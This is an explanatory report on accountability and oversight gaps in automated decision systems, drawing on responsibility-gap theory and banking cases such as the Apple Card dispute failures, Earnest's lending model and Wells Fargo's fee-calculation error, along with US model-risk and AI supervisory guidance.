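# Accountability and oversight failures in deployed automated decision systems

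## What does it mean to be accountable for an automated decision?

An automated decision system is software whose output decides, or largely determines, how an organisation treats a person or a piece of content. Banks use such systems to refuse loans and to block payments that look like fraud. Social media platforms use them to remove posts and rank the rest. The developer, which builds the system, is often a different firm from the deployer, which uses it on people. When the output is wrong, the customer may face an employee who cannot explain it, a deployer that blames the developer, and a developer that has never heard of the customer. The customer then lacks accountability, which requires an identifiable party to explain its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences.

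### From data to decision

*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how a bank might automate its lending. The bank's developers run a machine-learning algorithm on the card transactions and credit histories of past borrowers, including some who repaid and some who did not, to find patterns that go with repayment. The resulting model takes a new applicant's transactions and returns a probability that this person will repay. The probability becomes a decision only when someone at the bank picks a threshold, say 95%, and has the software refuse everyone below it. An applicant who scores 94% is refused, though an employee may review the case if the bank provides for it.

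The same template fits many other settings once the data and the objective change.

| Step | Loan refusal | Removed post | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Past borrowers' transactions and repayments | Old posts that moderators have labelled | A user's past clicks, comments, shares and viewing time |
| Score | Probability that the applicant repays | Probability that the post breaks a rule | Predicted engagement with each available post |
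| Threshold | Minimum probability for a loan | Probability above which the software removes the post | Usually none: the software sorts from highest to lowest |
| Action | Refusal | Removal | A place in the feed |
| Review | An employee reconsiders the application | A moderator reconsiders the post | None for a single placement; staff adjust the formula as a whole |

Engagement ranking, which orders a feed by predicted clicks, comments, shares and viewing time, differs from other automated decision systems because it largely determines what people see without issuing a decision to anyone. A refused applicant knows about the refusal, but when a post is ranked four-hundredth, neither its author nor a reader who stopped scrolling long before it gets any notice. Neither can point to a moment when the platform decided against them, so they can't use a remedy that starts with a complaint about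 a decision.

### An actor and a forum

The most influential definition of accountability in this field comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a political scientist's paper on the European Union. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Under this definition, an actor is not accountable if it is free to stay silent or only issues statements to the public at large.

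Bovens requires that the actor may face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. But he avoids the word "sanction", because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still win redress for people, and an audit office that exposes waste usually leaves it to parliament to act.

In the case of the refused loan, the bank is the actor, and the applicant, a regulator or a court can be the forum. If the bank sends a letter with reasons but nobody there will answer questions about it, and no outside body will look into it, accountability has stopped at the explanation. The software is neither actor nor forum. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) apply Bovens's scheme to machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, and they object to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it makes the technology the accountable party instead of its developers,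 owners and operators. They also read the scheme as requiring somebody to specify, for each system, who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

Transparency supports accountability but does not amount to it, though the two are often confused. A bank that publishes a description of its credit model is transparent and provides information a forum needs, but, as Bovens points out, no particular forum has to examine that information. Oversight means watching a system while it is in use, with the information, authority and time to correct or stop it. Staff who switch off a faulty fraud filter have exercised oversight even if nobody ever explains the blocked payments to the customers. Accountability mostly concerns past conduct, although people who expect to answer for something later tend to behave differently beforehand.

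Accountability for an automated decision depends on records of how the system behaved. *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop* (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) identifies the need for software to produce, preserve and present this evidence as a core problem. It also describes "symbolic compliance", in which a firm's practices do not match its public claims or its audit reports. A forum that receives only such a firm's paperwork may learn little about what the firm does, even after long questioning.

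Liability concerns who must legally compensate for a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse liability with responsibility as a whole. A firm can settle a claim without telling anyone what went wrong.

### How responsibility goes missing

Cooper and colleagues start from four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. The best known is the problem of many hands. No one person at a company makes all the decisions that go into its software. Separate teams write some modules and borrow others from outside, and the finished program relies on other programs and on hardware. When the program causes harm, the act that most visibly led to it may be far removed from the decision behind it.

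Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to a decision. In a lending system, one group turns the question of whom to lend to into a prediction task. Others choose the data, train many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on a measure they have picked. Another group monitors the model after release. Many teams also start with another company's general-purpose model, which itself took many people to build. If the system then treats some applicants worse than others, the cause may lie in the data, the measure of success, or the use of a component for a purpose its maker never specified. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think tracing such harms is a technical challenge that people can meet.

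A more radical argument would apply even to a machine with a single maker. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. With ordinary products, the operating instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

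Machines that learn while in use can create a responsibility gap, in which no person or firm meets the usual conditions for being responsible for a harm. Matthias imagines an office tower whose lifts adapt to the flow of passengers and one day leave an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting and a good deal of money is lost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own parameters since installation, and nobody in the building had ordered it.

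This argument is strongest for systems that continue learning after release. A bank that trains a credit model once and then freezes it can test the model on past applications before using it to refuse anyone. Matthias's weaker argument for frozen systems is that a neural network is still a black box, and its makers can only infer from its behaviour what it has learned.

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when control over an automated system is widely distributed, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

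One of Elish's cases is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. According to the preliminary report of the US accident investigators, the software did not recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features were off because Uber's software was driving. The driver did not brake in time, and video showed her glancing down. A prosecutor later found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, a reduced charge, and received three years of supervised probation, according to Reuters' *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

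The guilty plea does not refute Elish's claim that the person with limited control over the system ends up carrying most of the fault, because someone can be partly at fault and still be blamed out of proportion to their control. This does not happen every time. After the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the manufacturer. Elish notes that months of inquiry had already established a software error by the time the press took up the story. In a bank or on a platform, the nearest human is the analyst who clears fraud alerts or the moderator who confirms removals, and people tend to pay less attention when a machine does most of the work.

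### Is the gap a fact about the technology?

Philosophers disagree about how much of this follows from the nature of learning machines. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes fatalists, who think the gap cannot be resolved, from deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle it.

*Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) criticises the assumption that a technology determines who can be responsible for it. Societies already hold people responsible for outcomes they could not control, as strict liability does with manufacturers. Some writers also argue that engineers are responsible for dangerous products simply because they are engineers. In Johnson's view, a responsibility gap appears when people fail to set up a practice of holding someone responsible, and they can still set one up.

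In a newer version of the reply, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) observes that somebody must specify what a machine-learning system is to optimise before it can learn anything. People also select the training data, decide where to deploy the system and whom it will serve, type the requests, and monitor the results or fail to. In the lift example, somebody chose to minimise waiting time across the whole building, and that choice allowed one passenger to wait half an hour.

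Contracts can create an accountability gap even without machine learning. Another of Nissenbaum's barriers is "ownership without liability", software companies' habit of keeping the rights to a product while disclaiming responsibility for it in the terms of service. How a company is organised matters as much. When a bank replaces front-line staff with software, Caetano and colleagues explain, managers who could once rely on an employee's common sense must state their objectives exactly, which many have never had to do. Auditors who used to ask a clerk for reasons may find rules they cannot read and no record of why the system applied them. A bank can deal with much of this before launch by keeping records and naming an owner for the system. Bovens describes a shortcut that courts and regulators often take with the problem of many hands, which is to hold the organisation itself to account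 and work out individual shares of responsibility later.

The reply is convincing about who must answer and who must pay, but less convincing about blame. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate four gaps, which *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) lists as gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A statute or contract can appoint somebody to explain a harm and compensate for it, but it cannot make anyone culpable if everyone acted reasonably.

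Accountability can also be assigned to the wrong person. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) dismisses the gap as a "mirage" and divides responsibility among designers, deployers and operators, with operators responsible for verifying outputs. This puts operators back in Elish's crumple zone unless they have enough time and authority to do the checking. Hilbert is confident that the chain of human choices never breaks, but he lists how to divide responsibility among the people involved as an open problem.

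### Accurate overall, wrong about most of the people it flags

The choice of threshold can matter a great deal, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
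| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The detector classifies 989,910 payments correctly, an accuracy of about 99%. But only 900 of the 10,890 payments it flags are fraudulent, so its precision, the share of flagged cases that are correctly flagged, is about 8%. The other 9,990 are false positives, or legitimate payments flagged by mistake, so about eleven in twelve customers whose payments the bank stops have done nothing wrong.

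The cause is the base rate, meaning how common fraud is to begin with. There are 999 legitimate payments for every fraudulent one, so 1% of the legitimate ones is a far larger number than 90% of the frauds. In general,

precision = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ [(base rate × catch rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)].

Fraud would have to be about eleven times as common for half of this detector's alarms to be right. Overall accuracy does not show how many alarms are false. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of payments, more than the detector, but would catch no fraud.

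Moving the threshold changes who bears the errors. Suppose a stricter setting cuts false alarms to 0.1% of legitimate payments but catches only 60% of frauds. The bank then stops 999 innocent payments instead of 9,990, and precision rises to about 38%, but 400 frauds get through instead of 100. No formula can determine which setting is better, so somebody has to weigh stolen money against blocked wages and rent.

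Matthias discusses a choice of this kind in a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers accept more false positives to miss fewer cancers, and he concludes that the programmer, having done the best possible, cannot justly be held responsible for the false alarms. In a footnote he also sets aside statistical knowledge of a machine's errors, because it guarantees nothing about any single case. That is reasonable for one lift on one afternoon, but the bank can estimate before launch that it will stop about ten thousand legitimate payments in every million, even though it cannot say whose.

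Cooper and colleagues describe how such errors escape scrutiny. If a system performs as well as its developers promised, they can call each mistake expected and treat it like a "bug" that nobody could have avoided. Although an individual mistake may well have been unavoidable, someone at the bank approved the rate of mistakes, and a forum can ask that person to justify it.

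## How have automated decisions in banking failed customers?

In several of the best-documented failures in American banking, nobody seems to have measured the rate of mistakes, which a bank must do before it can justify that rate. Much of the software was simple. In one case, an overstated fee led a bank to refuse help to hundreds of homeowners. In another, customers' complaints never reached the bank because the customers had not finished filling out a form.

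### The Apple Card and the accusation of bias

In August 2019, Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card that customers manage on an iPhone. Advertisements described it as "created by Apple, not a bank", but Goldman decided who got credit and on what terms, and was responsible for customer service. In November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Goldman had offered him a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination and said a customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then said he had also received far better terms than his wife.

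The New York State Department of Financial Services, in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), found no violation of fair-lending law. Its statisticians ran a regression on the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers to compare outcomes for women and men with similar credit characteristics, such as credit scores, incomes and debts. The outcomes were similar. The department therefore found neither intentional discrimination nor disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, regardless of intent.

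The couples who complained often shared bank accounts but had different credit histories. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and the other had one. Goldman also didn't let cardholders add a spouse to their account, so each spouse had to apply separately.

The regression compared people with equal credit records, so it could not detect discrimination that had already shaped those records. The department warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past inequality.

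The department was more critical of how Goldman treated the people who asked for reasons. When the department inquired, the bank could name the factors behind every complainant's result, such as missed payments or heavy use of existing credit, but it had not given the customers that explanation. The law required a lender to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit, and Goldman made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal their terms. Within days of the complaints on Twitter, it dropped the waiting period and raised both wives' limits to match their husbands', which suggested to the department that the bank could have reviewed terms faster. Goldman could explain these decisions by an algorithm the entrepreneur had called a "black box", but it had not prepared its staff to do so. The department partly blamed internal deadlines and the pressure to launch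 by a particular date.

### The disputes that Goldman never answered, or never saw

The same rush did more measurable harm to customers who disputed a charge. Apple designed the "Report an Issue" function in the iPhone's Wallet app, and Goldman was supposed to investigate the disputes customers sent through it. Federal rules give a card issuer 30 days to acknowledge a written notice of a billing error and at most 90 days to resolve the dispute.

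The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces those rules, took action against both companies five years after the launch. Goldman accepted the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) without admitting or denying its findings. According to the order, Goldman's board heard on 16 August 2019, four days before the card went on sale, that the disputes system was "not fully ready" because of technological issues.

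The contract gave Apple the right to seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* argues that the board knew about the problems and went ahead because of this clause. The evidence on what the board understood is more mixed, since the same presentation advised that there were "no significant impediments to launch". But earlier presentations had warned of tight timelines, Goldman's first large-scale outsourcing of a call centre, and customer numbers that might grow faster than those of any previous card. The directors had the authority to postpone the launch and at least some of the information they needed to make that decision.

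Between the launch and at least December 2021, Goldman missed the deadline to acknowledge or the deadline to answer about 167,000 billing-error notices, and missed both for about 124,000 of them. It also held customers liable for tens of thousands of charges they had reported as unauthorised before reasonably investigating them. The CFPB attributed these mistakes to a combination of technology, internal processes and staff.

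Apple contributed to the failure in June 2020 by adding a second form to the app, which some customers received after they had already submitted a dispute. Apple asked them for "a little more information" without saying that the dispute would lapse if they left the form unfinished. When customers did not complete it, Apple did not pass their disputes on. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple, this happened tens of thousands of times, and neither company contacted the customers again or investigated. Apple accepted the order on the same terms as Goldman. A spokesperson quoted by Banking Dive said Apple strongly disagreed with the agency's account and had worked to fix "inadvertent issues" years earlier.

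Goldman had to pay a $45 million penalty and at least $19.8 million in redress, and Apple paid a $25 million penalty. The agency also now requires Goldman to credit a customer with the whole disputed amount if it fails to acknowledge a billing-error notice on time, regardless of who was right about the charge. This requirement doesn't bind Goldman's successors, however, and Goldman Sachs (2026) announced in January that the card would move to Chase. The companies expect the transfer to take about two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan to Take On Apple Credit-Card Business From Goldman* (2026).

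On 22 September 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, terminated its order against Apple and waived any alleged non-compliance, as the CFPB's *Apple Inc* page records. The order had more than four years left to run. Goldman's order appears to remain in force. As of July 2026, the docket on the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* page listed the original order and the bank's consent to it, but no termination.

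### Earnest and the tests that nobody ran

Goldman's directors at least received a warning, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest, an American student lender, did not run the tests that might have produced one. The allegation appears in the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that settled the state's case in 2025. Earnest denied the allegations, denied breaking any law, and settled to avoid litigation.

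Earnest's model for refinancing student loans scored applicants, and higher scores brought better interest rates. Until September 2017, one input was the cohort default rate, a federal measure of how often borrowers from a college default on their loans. An applicant with a good income and no missed payments could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had failed to repay. The state alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points this way. A model can have this effect without any data on race, because the racial makeup of colleges differs. Earnest allegedly never compared results across groups, which is usually the only way a lender can discover the effect.

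People at Earnest chose the variables and their weights by hand. They also wrote a rule, in place until June 2023, that automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card before any assessment of whether the person could repay. Matthias's worry about machines that learn things their makers cannot foresee therefore hardly applies here.

Earnest's policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules. The officer never received any certification, which was reason to ask whether this control was working.

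Earnest also gave some applicants the wrong reasons for refusing them. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice stating its specific reasons. Employees who refused applications chose these reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu omitted educational variables that the models used. If the true reason wasn't listed, the employee picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes produced nothing specific, and the application then went to an employee who couldn't see why the lending model had declined it. A graduate whose college had lowered their score might be given a different reason and try to fix the wrong problem.

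Earnest agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. The attorney general may pass some of it to consumers but doesn't have to. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) also lists changes to the company's practice, including an end to both the college variable and the immigration rule. The settlement requires Earnest to test its models for unfair results every year and to keep a record of each automated lending decision for four years. Those records may be more useful than the money to an applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

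### Wells Fargo's miscalculated fees

A calculation error at Wells Fargo made some homeowners appear ineligible for mortgage modifications they qualified for. When homeowners who had fallen behind on a mortgage asked for a modification, meaning easier repayment terms, the bank used an underwriting tool to check whether they qualified under the rules of various government-backed programmes. The tool overstated the attorneys' fees it included in the calculation.

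The borrowers had almost no way to catch this error. *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*, a law firm's account of the bank's regulatory filing, explains that the bank never charged customers the inflated fees. Customers therefore had no incorrect bill to dispute. Bank staff could have found the error by working through a sample of refusals by hand.

Wells Fargo found more customers harmed by wrongly denied loan modifications as it investigated further. Reuters' *Wells Fargo sees second underwriting error* (2018) reports that in August 2018 the bank disclosed it had wrongly denied modifications to 625 borrowers and foreclosed on 400 of them. By November, the count had risen to about 870 borrowers wrongly denied, of whom about 545 lost their homes, Fortune (2018) reported. The bank said these figures were subject to final validation, so they represent its count at the end of 2018.

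Wells Fargo corrected the first error in October 2015, after it had affected accounts for more than five years, according to WFAE (2018). Whoever made that correction knew that the tool had been wrong, yet the public disclosure came almost three years later. A related error in the same calculation continued to affect accounts until April 2018, when the bank introduced new controls. The bank found this second error through an "expanded review", a spokesman said in Inman's *Wells Fargo foreclosed on 500 people due to calculation error* (2018). A thorough check of the tool in 2015 might have spared the later victims.

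Wells Fargo initially set aside $8 million for the people affected, or about $12,800 for each of the first 625 borrowers, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes*. The bank also maintained that there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures, as IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018) reported. The bank is partly right, because some borrowers would have defaulted again even on easier terms. But nobody can now find out which ones, because the bank denied them modifications. Requiring each borrower to prove that a modification would have saved the house would therefore let the bank benefit from its own mistake.

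### Accounts closed without a reason

A customer whose bank closes an account after a money-laundering alert may learn only that the account is closed, whereas a homeowner whom Wells Fargo turned down at least knew what the bank had refused.

US banks must watch for signs of money laundering and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Because they handle millions of transactions a day, they use software to flag unusual patterns for analysts to review. Suppose a restaurant owner deposits $9,000 in cash several times a week. The money may be the restaurant's takings, but repeated deposits just under $10,000 can also be a way to avoid the report that banks must file on larger cash transactions. The software raises an alert, an analyst files a suspicious-activity report, and the bank may then close the account to avoid the risk, though it has no duty to do so. As with payment fraud, laundering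 is so rare that even a fairly accurate detector will flag many innocent people.

Federal law forbids the bank to tell the customer that it has filed a report. The rule is sensible because a launderer who learned of a report could move the money. It covers the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying transactions, so a bank can still ask the restaurant owner where the cash comes from. Once the bank has filed, though, a frank explanation of the closure could reveal the report, so it is safer for employees to say nothing. The lender's duty to give reasons does not help the customer, because it applies to credit and not to an ordinary current account. The bank is still accountable to its regulators, who can read the reports, but the customer cannot correct a mistake without being told what it is.

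Secrecy also prevents outsiders from matching account closures to reports, so they can't calculate how many closed accounts belonged to innocent people.

Banks have strong reasons to err on the side of suspicion. Federal regulators fined American Express $350 million for weak money-laundering controls, including alleged failures to detect and report $13 billion of potentially illicit activity over about a decade, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*. Banks have also been penalized for wrongly cutting customers off, though the nearest well-documented example concerns fraud rather than laundering. In the summer of 2020, U.S. Bank froze prepaid cards on which people received unemployment benefits and made them verify their identities to get their money. Banking Dive reports that the CFPB ordered the bank to pay $20.7 million and another regulator fined it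 $15 million, which together come to about a tenth of the American Express fine. The cases differ too much to treat that ratio as typical, but a compliance manager who compares them will see that missing suspicious activity costs a bank more than wrongly blocking customers.

U.S. Bank defended the freeze by citing a 40-fold rise in the benefits it had to distribute and more than $375 million in fraud it said it had prevented. It said that long holds affected a small portion of customers. Even a small portion matters when the frozen money is somebody's only income, and the fraud total does not measure how many of the frozen accounts were legitimate. The CFPB also ended this order early, in the same month it ended Apple's.

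American politicians and regulators also use "debanking" to mean the closure of accounts because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful trade. The complaint in those cases is that somebody at the bank disapproved of the customer, whereas a false alert may lead to a closure without anyone disapproving. A customer who is given no reason can't tell which kind of closure it was. The CFPB has pledged to act against allegedly discriminatory debanking, although Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* questions whether this fits within the agency's legal authority. Even if the campaign succeeded completely, the restaurant owner could still be left without an account, because a ban on political closures doesn't make a detector more precise or require anyone to explain its mistakes.

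### Why the errors lasted so long

Apple did not forward some Apple Card disputes to Goldman. Goldman could count only the disputes it received, so the missing ones did not appear in any backlog at the bank. The contract divided the tasks clearly enough. A daily comparison of the number of disputes customers opened in the app with the number that reached Goldman would have exposed the loss within weeks, but only if one of the companies had been responsible for making the comparison.

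Testing after launch would have taken little work in most of these cases. Earnest only needed to compare its approval rates across groups, and Wells Fargo only needed to redo the calculations behind some of its refusals. Firms tend to reserve such scrutiny for complicated models, and even bank supervisors may not think of a fee calculation or a form in an app as a model.

Banks that don't test their software usually rely on complaints to reveal faults, and in these cases that worked poorly. A bank that receives few complaints may conclude that its software works, when the fault that harmed customers also blocked their complaints or led them to contest the wrong reason for a decision. Publicity did not make up for this. The loudest protest about the Apple Card concerned credit limits that New York found lawful, and it came from people who mostly had good access to credit elsewhere. The unanswered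 disputes affected far more people but drew much less attention.

Outside regulators can find problems that a bank's own complaint desk misses, but the main federal regulator for consumer finance, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), has drawn back. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report published on 1 December 2026 by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the agency had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It has opened one new enforcement case since it changed its priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year before. The agency says it wants to reduce the burden on firms and respect the limits of its authority. It also ended some enforcement actions early, which spared Navy Federal Credit Union $80 million in redress to customers and Toyota's lending arm $40 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, US Bank Latest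 to Exit CFPB Enforcement Actions Early*. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the agency has also decided to stop publishing customers' own accounts of their complaints, so outsiders will find it harder to notice when many people describe the same fault.

More of the oversight now falls to the states, which brought the Earnest case and investigated the Apple Card's credit limits. The CFPB plans to give low priority to firms that a state has ample authority to supervise, but the GAO found that the CFPB has not defined "ample" or identified those firms.

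## What do bank supervisors require of models, and what has slipped through?

Like the CFPB, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) look at banks' software. Their examiners mainly check that banks are financially sound. For decision software, they rely on model risk management, a routine banks use to find errors in their own models. Supervisors designed it to catch errors that cost the bank money, and it is much less effective at catching those that harm only customers.

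### The checks a bank runs on a model

The bank in the earlier example, which refuses anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is below 95%, starts by entering its credit model in an inventory of every model it uses, is building or has recently retired. Software missing from the inventory gets none of the later checks, so it matters what the bank counts as a model.

The bank then ranks the models in its inventory by importance, which supervisors call materiality. A model ranks higher if more money depends on it, as with a large loan portfolio, or if the bank uses it to manage financial risk or meet a regulatory requirement. A low-ranked model may get little more than an entry in the inventory and an occasional performance check.

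Important models go through validation, in which people independent of the builders test them. For a credit model, these validators would check whether the past borrowers in its data resemble today's applicants, question the choice of variables and run the model on loans that were not used to build it. Supervisors want validators to provide "effective challenge", which means knowing enough to find a flaw, having no stake in approving the model and having enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

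Validation continues after launch, when the bank compares predictions with results. If it lends to 10,000 people whose average predicted chance of repaying is 97%, it should expect about 300 defaults. If 600 people default, the model overestimates repayment, and the bank should recalibrate or replace it. Supervisors apply the same principles to models that banks buy from vendors. A vendor may refuse to share its code or data, but the bank can still test how the model performs on the bank's own customers.

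A bank can compare a model's predictions with results only for the people it lends to, because it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. Bad loans soon show that a model is too generous, but the bank gets no similar evidence when a model is too harsh. It could lend to a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold and see how many repay, but it would have to accept some extra losses.

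### What changed in April 2026

American supervisors set out most of this routine in *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued jointly. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps the main steps but is less demanding of banks. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2 and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

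| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates | A "complex" method of this kind, but not simple arithmetic, fixed rules without such theories, or generative and agentic AI |
| Model risk | Potential for adverse consequences, such as financial loss, poor decisions or a damaged reputation | Potential for adverse financial consequences |
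| Banks covered | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, with allowance for size | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Review | At least once a year for each model | As often as the model warrants |
| If a bank does not comply | Supervisors expected banks to bring their policies into line | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

The promise not to criticise matters most, because an examiner who finds that a bank never validated its credit model can no longer criticise the bank simply for departing from the guidance. The agencies can still act if weak model management breaks a law or leads to an unsafe practice, but it is hard to show that a practice is unsafe before anyone has lost money. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words the promise more carefully, so that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism.

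The change may be smaller in practice than on paper. SR 11-7 was also nominally guidance, but the GAO concluded that it was a rule, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker. The piece predicts that examiners will keep asking questions.

The narrower definition of a model could exclude some of the software behind past failures, such as Wells Fargo's fee calculation, which looks like simple arithmetic. Earnest's green-card rule was fixed, so it would fall outside the definition even if the guidance applied to nonbank lenders. The agencies tell banks to decide for themselves which controls suit any tool the guidance does not cover. But the older, stricter guidance, SR 11-7, did not reliably catch such faults either. It was in force for most of the years in which Wells Fargo's errors went uncorrected.

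SR 26-2 also allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validating it, as long as the bank considers extra safeguards, such as limits on the model's use. A bank could easily treat a launch date like the Apple Card's as an urgent need.

At the same time, the OCC withdrew some older documents, which its *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists. One was the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance issues. SR 26-2 has no counterpart to that appendix.

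### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and AI agents, which take a series of actions on their own to complete tasks, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". In April they promised to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on banks' use of AI. Bankers welcomed the plan in ABA Banking Journal (2026), but as of early December 2026 the agencies do not appear to have published the request. Meanwhile, Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, mostly to find out what banks are doing with it.

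In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for these conversations. Following an executive order, it calls the technology "super intelligence", but the term covers the systems that US law already called artificial intelligence, so it can include a bank's chatbot that doesn't exceed human ability.

The framework has six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent freeze accounts that appear hacked. An examiner would look at which accounts the agent may freeze (purpose), what happens if it freezes one wrongly (risk), what stops it from exceeding its permissions (control), and who monitors it and who is accountable for its use (oversight). The examiner would also look at whether the bank can notice a wave of wrongful freezes, stop it and repair the damage while continuing to serve customers (resilience), and at evidence,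 such as tests and audits, that the controls still work (assurance).

The OCC suggests that banks classify each use of AI by its potential consequences, how much agency the software has and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also lists reversibility and the impact on customers among the factors a bank may consider. Classifying AI this way protects customers better than ranking it by portfolio size, because an agent that wrongly freezes a few hundred accounts could rank high even if the bank loses almost nothing.

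The OCC's framework for bank examiners sets no enforceable standards for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the framework leaves borrowers unprotected. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's complaints that the OCC has not dealt with models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and has left banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. The group also says the OCC left out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

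Lenders must still give specific reasons for refusing credit, which qualifies the complaint about unexplained refusals. The OCC acknowledges that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but the framework sets no standard for how lenders explain refusals.

Better Markets' criticism about boards is better supported. According to Morrison Foerster, a board and its senior managers "may" set a risk appetite for AI (the amount of risk they will accept) and "may" name accountable executives, so they are free to do neither. The same passage also supports the charge of inconsistency, because the OCC elsewhere tells examiners that AI is not a separate risk category and that banks need no separate risk appetite for it.

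There is still a good case for flexible guidance. An annual validation makes little sense for a language model that its vendor updates every few weeks, and detailed rules for today's agents might be out of date before banks had complied with them. According to the opinion piece in American Banker, rigid use of SR 11-7 was slowing thoughtful deployment of language models. Delay can also hurt customers if better software would have caught a fraud or approved a sound loan.

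The same piece warns, though, that removing a framework that does not fit is different from leaving nothing in its place. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) likewise argues that banks must face the risks even if definitive guidance is impractical. Supervisors could let banks choose their methods and still require a result, for example that a bank can show how often its agent freezes the wrong account, and that requirement would still apply after software updates.

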